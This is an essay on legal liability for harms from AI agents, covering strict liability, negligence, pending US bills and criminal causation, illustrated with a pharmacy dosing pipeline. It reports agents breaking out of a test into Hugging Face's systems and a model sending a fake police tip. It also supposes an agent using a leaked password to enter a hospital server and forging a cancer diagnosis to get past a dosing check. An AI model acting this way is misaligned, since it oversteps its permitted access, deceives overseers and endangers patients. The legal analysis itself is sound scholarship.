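Strict liability helps the patient even if the developer was careless. In the earlier figures, careless training caused only one misreading in three, which was too few for a negligence claim without better evidence. She can still recover for a defect, because the court then considers what would have happened if the reading had been right, rather than if the training had been careful, so all three misreadings count.

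In **variant 2**, where the misreading and a corrupted database entry were each enough to cause the harm, the patient's claim fails the but-for test even if she doesn't have to prove carelessness. She therefore needs the NESS test or section 27 of the Restatement to establish causation. Even then, Wright would excuse the developer if nobody was to blame for the corrupted entry.

Liability for a dangerous activity could produce a different answer in variant 2, depending on what the court removes when it asks whether the overdose would still have happened. If it removes only the misreading, the overdose still happens. If it removes the model, the agent can't place any order, so the model appears to be a but-for cause. But the same would be true if the model had read everything correctly and passed on a corrupted dose. This approach would make a developer a factual cause of nearly every accident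 in any pipeline that used its model.

Strict liability needs a limit beyond but-for causation, and legal cause can provide it, as it did in *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954). Blasting in Washington State frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The blasting was a but-for cause of the loss, but the state's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the loss did not result from the risks that make blasting abnormally dangerous, such as flying debris and violent vibration. A court could similarly hold a developer strictly liable for its model's unpredictable behaviour but not for a wrong number that the model copied accurately. A statute that covers all harm "caused by" a model would need a similar limit, preferably stated in its text.

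### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan offers what he calls a qualified defence of negligence as the main law for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Negligence law applies to almost any risky conduct, so courts don't have to decide whether a model is a product or whether releasing it resembles blasting. It also takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

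Suppose, again with invented figures, that pharmacy staff would make 12 serious dosing errors in 10,000 orders and the model makes 2. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm from those 2 errors but isn't automatically paid for preventing the other 10. If the payments exceed its profits, it may withdraw a model that makes patients safer. In a negligence case, a court can consider the 10 prevented errors when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

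This argument is stronger when the benefits reach people who pay nothing, such as patients helped years later by research that a model sped up. It applies less well to the pharmacy, which would have been liable for many of its own staff's errors and so should be willing to pay the developer for avoiding them.

Ramakrishnan thinks current negligence law is inadequate and proposes a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. A claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model acted in a way closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. A tenfold overdose seems likely to qualify, at least if the developer had marketed the model for handling prescriptions.

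This would bring negligence close to strict liability in practice and address much of the complaint about hidden evidence. But a jury could still find that the developer had been careful. A doctrine about proving carelessness also doesn't obviously help a patient show that the carelessness *caused* this misreading, which was the harder problem when the odds were one in three.

Other critics worry that strict liability would excuse parties other than the developer. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive lawsuits. If victims can always collect from a wealthy developer, they have less reason to pursue the pharmacy that dropped a safety check. The institute's strict liability bill exempts deployers, tool providers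 and users. It leaves existing negligence claims against them in place, but whether the pharmacy stays careful depends on whether anyone brings those claims.

Ramakrishnan also warns that tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. The public depends on developers to discover many of those risks. For example, Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

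That problem seems at least as serious for negligence as for strict liability. If a company releases a model despite an internal report predicting unit errors, the report is strong evidence of carelessness, which is irrelevant to a strict liability claim for ordinary damages. The report could still help prove a defect under either rule. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can fix this and that governments urgently need to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs.

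### Bills before Congress

Federal proposals differ in how far they relieve victims of proving fault.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | For which harms | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and deployers in certain situations | Physical, financial and reputational injury, property damage, and highly offensive distortion of a person's behaviour | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect; and causation |
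| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm that their AI agents cause | Causation, but not carelessness |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers | Foreseeable harm | Breach of a duty of care, and causation |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, which would end the dispute about whether a model on a remote server is a product. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form.

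The bill imposes strict liability only in part, because two of its four routes to liability require negligence, in design or in warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claimant can challenge a design by pointing to a reasonable alternative or by showing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The patient could also ask the court to infer a defect without identifying it, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not "solely the result of other causes".

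Lanphear notes that state courts usually require a claimant who relies on such an inference to exclude other reasonable explanations. The patient in variant 1 can't do that, because the database did fail. Under the bill's "solely" wording, she would only have to show that the database's failure was not the whole explanation. Lanphear doubts that courts can say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, whose behaviour varies with its training, safeguards, setting and prompt. That doubt is reasonable for many chatbot conversations, but less so for a tenfold overdose from a misread unit.

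The rules for deployers are more complicated. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a section-by-section summary, sets out four situations:

- A deployer that substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it, is liable as if it were a developer.
- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer stands in for it and can seek the money back from the developer.
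- If the developer is in court and solvent, and the deployer neither modified nor misused the system, the court must dismiss the deployer.
- If both contributed to the harm and both are liable under the bill, they may be jointly and severally liable.

Suppose the pharmacy bought a finished agent and carelessly let it order drugs without a pharmacist's check. Leaving out a check is probably neither a modification nor an intentional misuse, so the court would dismiss the pharmacy from the federal claim. Critics of developer liability fear this outcome. The patient could still sue the pharmacy for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

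But the pharmacy in the dosing case built its own agent, and the bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, including for their own commercial use. The pharmacy would be the agent's developer, so the dismissal rule wouldn't protect it. The database company might be a developer too, because the definition of an AI system includes data systems and tools that use algorithms to support decisions. On this reading, the bill would spread liability across much of the pipeline, and the patient would still have to link each company's product to her overdose.

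Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) goes further towards strict liability. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Lawmakers use such drafts to invite comments before they introduce a bill. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In variant 1, this rule would give the patient a claim against a careful developer. In variant 2, her claim would depend on which test of factual cause the courts applied.

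Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act as a draft that puts a duty of care on both developers and deployers. That approach is closer to Ramakrishnan's position than to Weil's. Another Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would instead give developers immunity for errors that occur when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client, provided that they publish its known limitations and failure modes and have not been reckless. Its drafters seem to have had professionals such as doctors and pharmacists in mind. But if an agent orders a drug before any pharmacist reviews the order, the developer may struggle to show that a professional was using the product.

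### Who can prevent which failures

The dispute depends partly on what it costs to prevent errors at different points in the pipeline. Suppose a model handles 50 million orders a year for many pharmacies and misreads 10,000 of them. The developer could halve the misreadings with $2 million of extra training, or $400 for each error avoided. The pharmacies could instead run an automatic dose check for one cent an order. If the check caught 99 per cent of the errors, it would prevent 9,900 at about $51 each.

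The check costs less per error prevented, which seems to favour making pharmacies liable, but the extra training may be worthwhile too. The check would still miss 100 errors, and the training would prevent 50 of those at $40,000 each, far less than the loss avoided if each error causes a $1,000,000 injury. A good rule would therefore give both parties a reason to act. Strict liability for developers could do this if pharmacies remained liable for carelessness and bore a share of the loss.

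Real figures could change the answer. If extra training barely reduces misreadings, strict liability will mostly work as insurance that pharmacies pay for through higher prices. If developers keep finding improvements that no court would have known to demand, Weil's argument becomes much stronger, because negligence law gives developers little reason to look for such improvements. Developers could test this by measuring error rates on the same prescriptions after each change in training and recording what the change cost.

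Investigators would also need to know how real accidents begin. A developer can reduce unit misreadings in every pharmacy at once, but it can do very little about a corrupted entry in another company's database or a clinician who has muted warnings. If most overdoses turn out to begin in the last two ways, making the developer pay might still compensate patients, but it wouldn't prevent many overdoses.

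## The view that criminal law leaves some harms with no one responsible

The rules considered so far decide who pays, whereas criminal law decides who deserves punishment. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended or knew as well as what they caused. Some legal scholars think AI agents have exposed a gap here, because an agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though no person involved had the state of mind that the crime requires. The prosecutor then has nobody to charge, though the victim may still have a good claim for damages.

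That argument is mainly about guilty minds, but a prosecution can also fail on causation.

### Causation beyond reasonable doubt

Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included heroin from a dealer named Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum of 20 years in prison for the dealer if a death "results from" the use of the drug. Banka had also taken several other drugs, and the medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. According to the Federalist Society's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause, the jury convicted Burrage, and the appeals court upheld the instruction.

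In *Burrage v. United States*, all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse. Scalia (2014) explained that "results from" normally means but-for causation. He reasoned that Congress could have written "contributes to" but did not, and that a looser test would have left judges to guess how large a contribution was enough.

The decision does not rule out a different answer in variant 2 of the dosing case, where the model's misreading and the corrupted database entry would each have caused the overdose alone. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, the holding applies only to drugs that were not an "independently sufficient cause" of death. Scalia acknowledged that courts have sometimes convicted without but-for causation, for example when one attacker stabs a victim at the same moment that another shoots him, and either wound would have killed him.

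The exception for causes that are sufficient on their own would not help where a pharmacy follows the majority of three models and all three are wrong, because no single answer is enough to form a majority. Each developer is a cause under the NESS test, but a statute worded like the one in *Burrage* would probably apply to none of them.

Many American states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Section 2.03 of the Code also starts with but-for causation. Its official commentary describes the result of the stabbing and the shooting as a death from two mortal blows, for which both attackers were necessary. Wright and Puppe's objection to redescribing the overdose applies here too.

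Section 2.03 then ties legal cause to the defendant's state of mind:

- If the crime requires purpose or knowledge, the result must be one that the defendant intended or contemplated.
- If it requires recklessness or negligence, the result must fall within the risk that the defendant knew about or should have known about.
- If it requires no guilty mind at all, the result must be a probable consequence of the conduct.

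Under the first two rules, it doesn't matter that a different person was hurt. It also doesn't matter that the harm happened in a different way, as long as it was the same kind of harm and was not "too remote or accidental" to affect guilt fairly. An overdose is plainly the kind of harm a careless supplier of dosing software should expect, but it is less clear that a pharmacy should expect its software to break into a hospital's computers.

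The standard of proof matters most when the fault is an omission. In *Broughton* (2020), a man failed to get medical help for his girlfriend, who had taken a drug at a music festival and died. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 per cent. The English Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because the 10 per cent chance that she would have died anyway left reasonable doubt. A claimant suing for damages would have won easily on the same evidence. If the patient in the dosing case died, a prosecutor who blamed the database company for omitting a warning would need to show that the clinician would almost certainly have read the warning and stopped the order.

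English courts can find that a defendant caused a harm even if he was not its main cause. In *Pagett* (1983), a man used a teenage girl as a human shield while he fired at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction because he had contributed significantly to her death, and the officers' reasonable act of self-defence did not break the link between his conduct and the death.

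*Hughes* (2013) sets a lower limit on what counts as a contribution. Michael Hughes was driving without insurance or a full licence when a driver who had taken heroin veered across the road, hit his van and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while uninsured and unlicensed. The crash could not have happened if Hughes had stayed at home, but the UK Supreme Court held that he could be guilty only if some fault in his driving had contributed more than minimally to the death. By analogy, a pharmacy that runs an AI agent without a required permit should not be guilty of causing a patient's death merely because the agent was running.

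A later actor's choice can also end an earlier actor's criminal responsibility. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had made a free and informed decision. Similarly, if a clinician notices a tenfold dose and approves it anyway, that decision might clear the companies that supplied the software. But a clinician who approves the order without noticing the dose has not made an informed decision to give it, so *Kennedy* is of little help to the companies in this more common case.

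### Why guilt has no percentages

Each offender is guilty of the whole crime. If a jury convicts both a software executive and a clinician of manslaughter, it does not divide the guilt between them, and the conviction of one is no defence for the other. The formulas for causal shares have no role in the verdict, but a judge can consider a defendant's smaller part when choosing a sentence or ordering restitution, which is compensation that an offender pays to the victim as part of the criminal case.

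*Paroline v. United States* (2014) shows how hard it is to set restitution when there are many offenders. Doyle Paroline possessed two images of a woman's abuse as a child. Her losses came to nearly $3.4 million, and thousands of people may have seen the images. The trial court awarded nothing because the government could not show how much of the loss Paroline's crime had caused, but the appeals court held him liable for all of it.

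The Supreme Court rejected both results. It told trial judges to choose an amount that reflects the offender's "relative role in the causal process", based on factors such as how many other offenders there were, how many images he had, and whether he had passed them on or helped to make them. The Court gave no formula. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender in such cases. The minimum spares victims some of the dispute, but it is not based on what any one offender caused.

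Other federal restitution orders are more flexible. If several defendants contributed to a loss, the judge may make each liable for all of it or divide it according to their contributions and finances. A judge sentencing two AI companies could therefore face the same choices as in a civil case, but only after a jury had convicted both.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

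The basic offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Justice Department policy says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. As Johnson points out, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under current law.

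Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for developers, made a broader claim in October. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might behave in a way the law would punish in a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." This is plausible for some offences as a claim about criminal law, but it is too strong if it includes civil liability, since a hospital could at least sue for negligence if an agent crashed its server.

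Ohm's position is narrower. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm thinks state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account. Ohm sees the difficulty in criminal laws that require intent, a standard written for human offenders. The changes Ohm proposed at the hearing were mostly civil. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, they include a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, and strict liability if the attack leads to death or serious injury.

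In a hypothetical example of the gap, a pharmacy tells its agent to find out whether a patient has a newer prescription elsewhere. When a hospital's server denies it access, the agent finds a nurse's password in a leaked file, logs in and copies the record. Its repeated queries then crash the server. The agent used unlawful means to pursue a lawful goal, and nobody at the pharmacy or the model developer suggested or expected the break-in.

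### Innocent agency

Criminal law has long used the doctrine of innocent agency to deal with people who get someone else to carry out a crime. In *Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's young child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The court held the mother guilty of murder. Neither the nurse nor the child had a guilty mind, so the law treated the killing as the mother's own act, even though it happened in a way she had not planned. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be an offence if they did it themselves.

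The doctrine works well against a thief who sends an AI agent to steal hospital records. The thief is responsible even though the agent is not a person, just as a burglar who uses a drone is still a burglar. The thief also remains responsible if the agent chose its own route into the server.

Innocent agency does not help in the pharmacy case, because it lets a court treat the agent's *act* as the human's but still requires the human to have a guilty mind. The mother in *Michael* wanted her baby to die, whereas the pharmacy's manager wanted an up-to-date prescription. The case against the manager would be stronger if the hospital had already refused the pharmacy access and the manager had told the agent to get the record by tonight, no matter how. American courts can treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew it, so a manager who expected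 a break-in and took care not to ask might be guilty.

### Recklessness

A person is reckless if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argue that recklessness may be enough for liability under the existing hacking law. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They think a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it a route to outside networks could plausibly fall under this provision.

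The wording is a serious obstacle because it requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. In the pharmacy example, the provision would cover a manager who meant the agent to break in and only risked crashing the server, but it would not clearly cover one who only risked both the break-in and the crash.

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and crashed many of them. The appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris wrote the program to get into computers that he had no permission to use in that way, so there was little doubt that the access was intentional. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case in which a carmaker's software update damaged a customer's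 car. Porsche had at least meant to send the update to the cars that received it.

A company that tests its models' hacking skills differs from Morris because it intends the models to break into computers it has provided for the purpose. The Model Penal Code lets a prosecutor carry a guilty intention over from the intended victim to the actual one. But a company can authorise attacks on its own test machines, so its original intention was innocent and there is no guilty intention to carry over.

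Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, made a better argument to Johnson: the first company whose agents broke into someone else's system could say it had not known this was possible, but no company can say so after a second, third or fourth incident. If the pharmacy's manager had read about several such break-ins and left the agent running without limits, recklessness would be much easier to prove.

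It's less clear that the argument proves intent. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state for unauthorised access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to exclude careless access. Even knowledge is complicated to prove when a company knows only a rate. If an agent breaks into a computer once in every 10,000 tasks and the company runs a million tasks, it can expect about 100 break-ins, and the Model Penal Code counts practical certainty about a result as knowledge. But a carmaker is also practically certain that some of its cars will kill people, and courts don't normally treat that as knowingly killing them. A prosecutor would probably need to show that the company could have prevented the break-ins at reasonable cost and chose not to, which is an argument for recklessness.

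English law has much the same gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, recklessly impairing a computer is an offence only if the person knows that their act is unauthorised.

Recklessness is more useful for offences defined by harm or danger. Many states punish anyone who recklessly puts others in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one is hurt. If the hospital's server also controlled patients' medication, a company that had ignored repeated warnings about its agent could face such a charge. So the gap seems widest for crimes like hacking, theft and fraud, which depend on what the offender meant to do to someone else's property.

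### Negligence offences

A few crimes require only serious carelessness. In England, a defendant is guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if they breached a duty of care to the victim, the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death and caused the death, and a jury considers the conduct bad enough to be criminal. The Model Penal Code has a similar offence of negligent homicide.

These offences fit the dosing case better than the break-in. If the patient died, a prosecutor could argue that muting dose warnings, or releasing a dosing model without testing its handling of units, was grossly negligent. The prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone intended harm. But the offences mostly cover deaths, so they don't apply when an agent copies a medical record or empties a bank account. They would apply to the pharmacy's agent only if a patient died because of the server crash and the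 danger had been obvious beforehand.

Legislatures sometimes go further and create offences that don't require proof of knowledge. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although nobody proved that he knew about the shipments. His responsible share in the business that produced the violation was enough. A similar offence covering harms caused by AI agents would close most of the gap in responsibility. The objection is that courts could convict an executive who had behaved well, which is easier to defend when the penalty is a small fine than when it is prison.

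### Prosecuting the company

In American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) established this rule. If the pharmacy's own technician had used the nurse's password to check a prescription, a prosecutor could have charged the pharmacy as well as the technician.

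However, an AI agent is not an employee, and the rule only works if a human had a guilty mind. Some courts have combined what different employees knew. This helps to prove knowledge if one employee knew that the agent had found the password and another knew that it could log in without approval. But combining their knowledge doesn't establish an intention that none of them had.

A court could instead treat the agent's apparent purpose as the company's own. Gervais and Nay offer factors for deciding when an AI's conduct counts as intentional, such as whether it persists when it meets obstacles. Those factors would support this approach for an agent that went looking for a password after a refusal. It would be a bold step in a criminal case, because American courts usually resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

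Britain has a corporate offence that does not require a guilty individual. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. A prosecutor could use evidence of poor testing, weak permissions and ignored reports without having to establish whether the AI had any intent. The offence applies only to deaths, and a convicted organisation pays a fine.

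### Charges after automated-driving crashes

Cases involving self-driving and partly automated cars give some idea of whom prosecutors charge when a machine performs most of a task. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

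The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot bring charges, found that Vasquez had failed to watch the road and that Uber had assessed its risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system. The software also failed to classify Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

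In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at high speed and hit another car, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years of probation, and a judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

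In both cases, prosecutors found a human with a clear duty to watch and an offence that did not require intent, so the cases do not support the claim that nobody answers for what a machine does. They suggest that criminal law may hold the person closest to the machine responsible even when a company designed both the system and its supervision. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, however, and the evidence against a distracted driver is usually simpler than the evidence against an engineering department.

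The clinician who muted warnings in variant 4 is in a position somewhat like Vasquez's. No one is in a similar position with the pharmacy's records agent, which processes thousands of requests without anyone watching each one, so a prosecutor who looks for the nearest careless human may find none.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates offences for companies that give false safety information about a self-driving vehicle or leave important information out, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. A prosecutor can prove what a company knew about its test results more easily than what it intended a car to do on a particular occasion.

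### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any AI developer over the 2026 break-ins. Johnson discussed charges only as a possibility in October, and Cohen and colleagues had found no court ruling on how the hacking law applies to such models. California's case against OpenAI is a civil suit. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent a letter calling OpenAI's test "reckless" and demanding details, but the letter has no legal effect on whether anyone committed a crime.

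An executive order of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It could lead to more prosecutions of human hackers, but a president can't remove the intent requirement from a statute.

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want Congress to do that. On 1 October 2026 they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, developers would have to put safety first or "Face Prison Time". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but LaCasse reported a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. It was still a proposal on 10 October, when Stanciuc described it alongside Trahan's draft.

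A US senator's bill on AI agent liability would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create both criminal and civil liability. The Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out separate terms for developers and for the operators who run the agents.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law now | Intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Same |
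| Hawley's plan, as Roll Call reported it | Deployed the agent recklessly | Designed the agent recklessly |
| Bill, as 葉 reports it | Knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss | Failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |

The operator's rule is hard to interpret in this form. If the operator must know that the agent will cause damage, the pharmacy's manager is innocent. If deploying an agent while ignoring a known risk is enough, as Hawley's plan suggests, the manager could be guilty if he or she had read about earlier break-ins. Convictions would depend on whether the final text applies "recklessly" to the operator or to the agent, and applying it to the agent makes little sense.

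The developer's rule is stricter, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. Prosecutors could easily meet it by late 2026, when developers were testing their models' hacking skills and publishing reports of break-ins. Most trials would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Juries are used to deciding this in negligence cases, but here a conviction could mean prison, and the technology has few settled standards.

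In a pipeline, the court would also have to decide who the developer is. The pharmacy built the agent and gave it access to the internet, while another company trained the model. Both could have limited what the agent did with a stolen password. Models that anyone can download complicate this because, as 葉 notes, users can remove their safety limits. If a user removes a safeguard that was reasonable when the developer released the model, the developer should have a good defence, at least if removing it was not trivial.

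Relaxing the intent requirement would leave the problem of causation. If the final text punishes a developer whose missing safeguards *result in* damage, then under *Burrage* prosecutors would probably have to prove but-for causation beyond reasonable doubt. They would need to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this agent from using this password. If an expert reran the task 100 times with the safeguard in place and the agent still broke in 10 times, the evidence would be much like that in *Broughton*. Congress could avoid this problem by making it an offence to release an agent without reasonable safeguards, whether or not the agent went on to hack anyone.

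## Whether the AI agent's own choice breaks the causal chain

A company whose carelessness was a factual cause of harm can still avoid liability by arguing that a later event should be treated as the legal cause instead. Lawyers call the later event an intervening act, and if it relieves the company of liability, a superseding cause. In an AI pipeline, the agent's own choice is an obvious candidate.

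Variant 5 tests whether the agent's own choice breaks the causal chain, because the agent does something that resembles a decision. In the four dosing variants, the components only make mistakes. In Variant 5, the model misreads a unit, and the agent orders ten times the right dose. This time the database works and rejects the order, because only cancer patients may have that much of the drug. The pharmacy has instructed the agent to complete every refill, so the agent adds a cancer diagnosis to the patient's record and resubmits the order. The database accepts it, and the patient suffers the same overdose as before.

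Assume that careful training would not have prevented the misreading, but that the developer and the pharmacy were careless in other ways. In the developer's tests, the model had sometimes changed data to get past a refusal, and the developer sold it without fixing this. The pharmacy let the agent edit patient records that it only needed to read. Correcting either fault would have left the database's refusal in place, so both companies are but-for causes of the overdose, though each would like to attribute it to the agent.

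### Choice, foreseeability and risk

Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, also gave the classic account of when a causal chain breaks. They held that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally breaks the chain if the person intended the harm. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes a case that fits this rule. In *Watson v. Kentucky*, a railway carelessly derailed a tank car and spilled petrol into a street, where it caught fire and exploded. The court held that the railway was not liable if a bystander had lit the petrol on purpose, but could be if he had ignited it accidentally while lighting a cigar.

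A coincidence can also break the causal chain. If a driver injures a pedestrian and a tree then falls on the ambulance, the driver is not normally responsible for the injuries the tree causes. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers treats abnormality and choice as the two main principles in Hart and Honoré's theory, and finds support for both in experimental psychology.

Most American courts now rely less on the nature of the later act than on whether the defendant could have foreseen it. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid. The worker sued the contractor for failing to secure the site, and the court let a jury decide, because the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated".

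English judges have sometimes asked for more than foreseeability. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from a camp while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords let the claim against the Home Office proceed, but Lord Reid thought a later human act breaks the causal chain unless it was very likely.

The Restatement (Third) replaces these tests with one about risk. Section 29 limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm. A court lists the dangers that made the conduct careless and checks whether the harm was one of them. Open Casebook notes that the Third Restatement drops the phrase "superseding cause" but reaches much the same results as the Second, under which a foreseeable crime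 did not relieve a careless defendant of liability.

In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue that section 34 misdescribes the law. In their example, a defective car stalls on a railway crossing. In one version, a malicious train driver has time to stop but runs the car down. In the other, a sinkhole opens and swallows it. Under section 34, the carmaker escapes liability in both versions because the event was too odd to be among the dangers of selling a car that stalls. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this ignores the most important fact about the train driver, that he killed someone on purpose. They also cite decisions that section 34 can't easily explain. For example, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after terrorists bombed a building, even though terrorists' use of fertiliser in bombs is much less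 odd than a sinkhole swallowing a car.

The objection may be right about human wrongdoers, but it matters less for an AI agent. Part of the reason for letting a deliberate wrongdoer's act end the causal chain is to direct victims towards the person most obviously responsible, and the agent that altered the patient's record can't pay her anything.

### Whether software can be an intervening agent

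Kowert reports other writers' suggestion that a learning AI system could behave so unpredictably that courts would treat its behaviour as a superseding cause. The argument is that developers train a model instead of writing each rule, and that once they have sold it, other people's data and instructions shape what it does. A developer can't guard against an act it had no way of predicting, and negligence law doesn't usually hold people liable for failing to do the impossible.

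In the version Kowert discusses, systems were expected to keep learning after the sale. Most language models now stay fixed after release, so a developer can at least test the same model its customers will use. But a fixed model can still surprise people when a customer gives it new tools and instructions, as the pharmacy did.

The usual reply is that only a person can break the chain. An agent's act is not a free, deliberate and informed human act, so under Hart and Honoré's rule it no more breaks the chain than an animal's act would. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and maul someone. The zoo can't avoid liability by arguing that the tiger was the superseding cause.

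The reply that the agent is not a person is correct, but it addresses only half of Hart and Honoré's theory. An event that nobody could have expected, such as a sinkhole opening under a car, can also relieve the carmaker of liability. A developer can therefore argue that the alteration of the record was a freak event, without claiming that the agent chose to make it. Neither argument helps the zoo, because a tiger is not a person and a loose tiger can be expected to maul people.

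*Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason to reject the first argument, warning that companies could avoid liability by using AI if it could count as an intervening agent. Suppose a human technician at the pharmacy had added the false diagnosis to get the order through. The pharmacy would owe the patient $1,000,000, because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs at work. If an AI agent did the same thing and its choice broke the causal chain, the pharmacy would owe nothing. It could then reduce its liability by replacing staff with agents and supervising the agents as little as possible.

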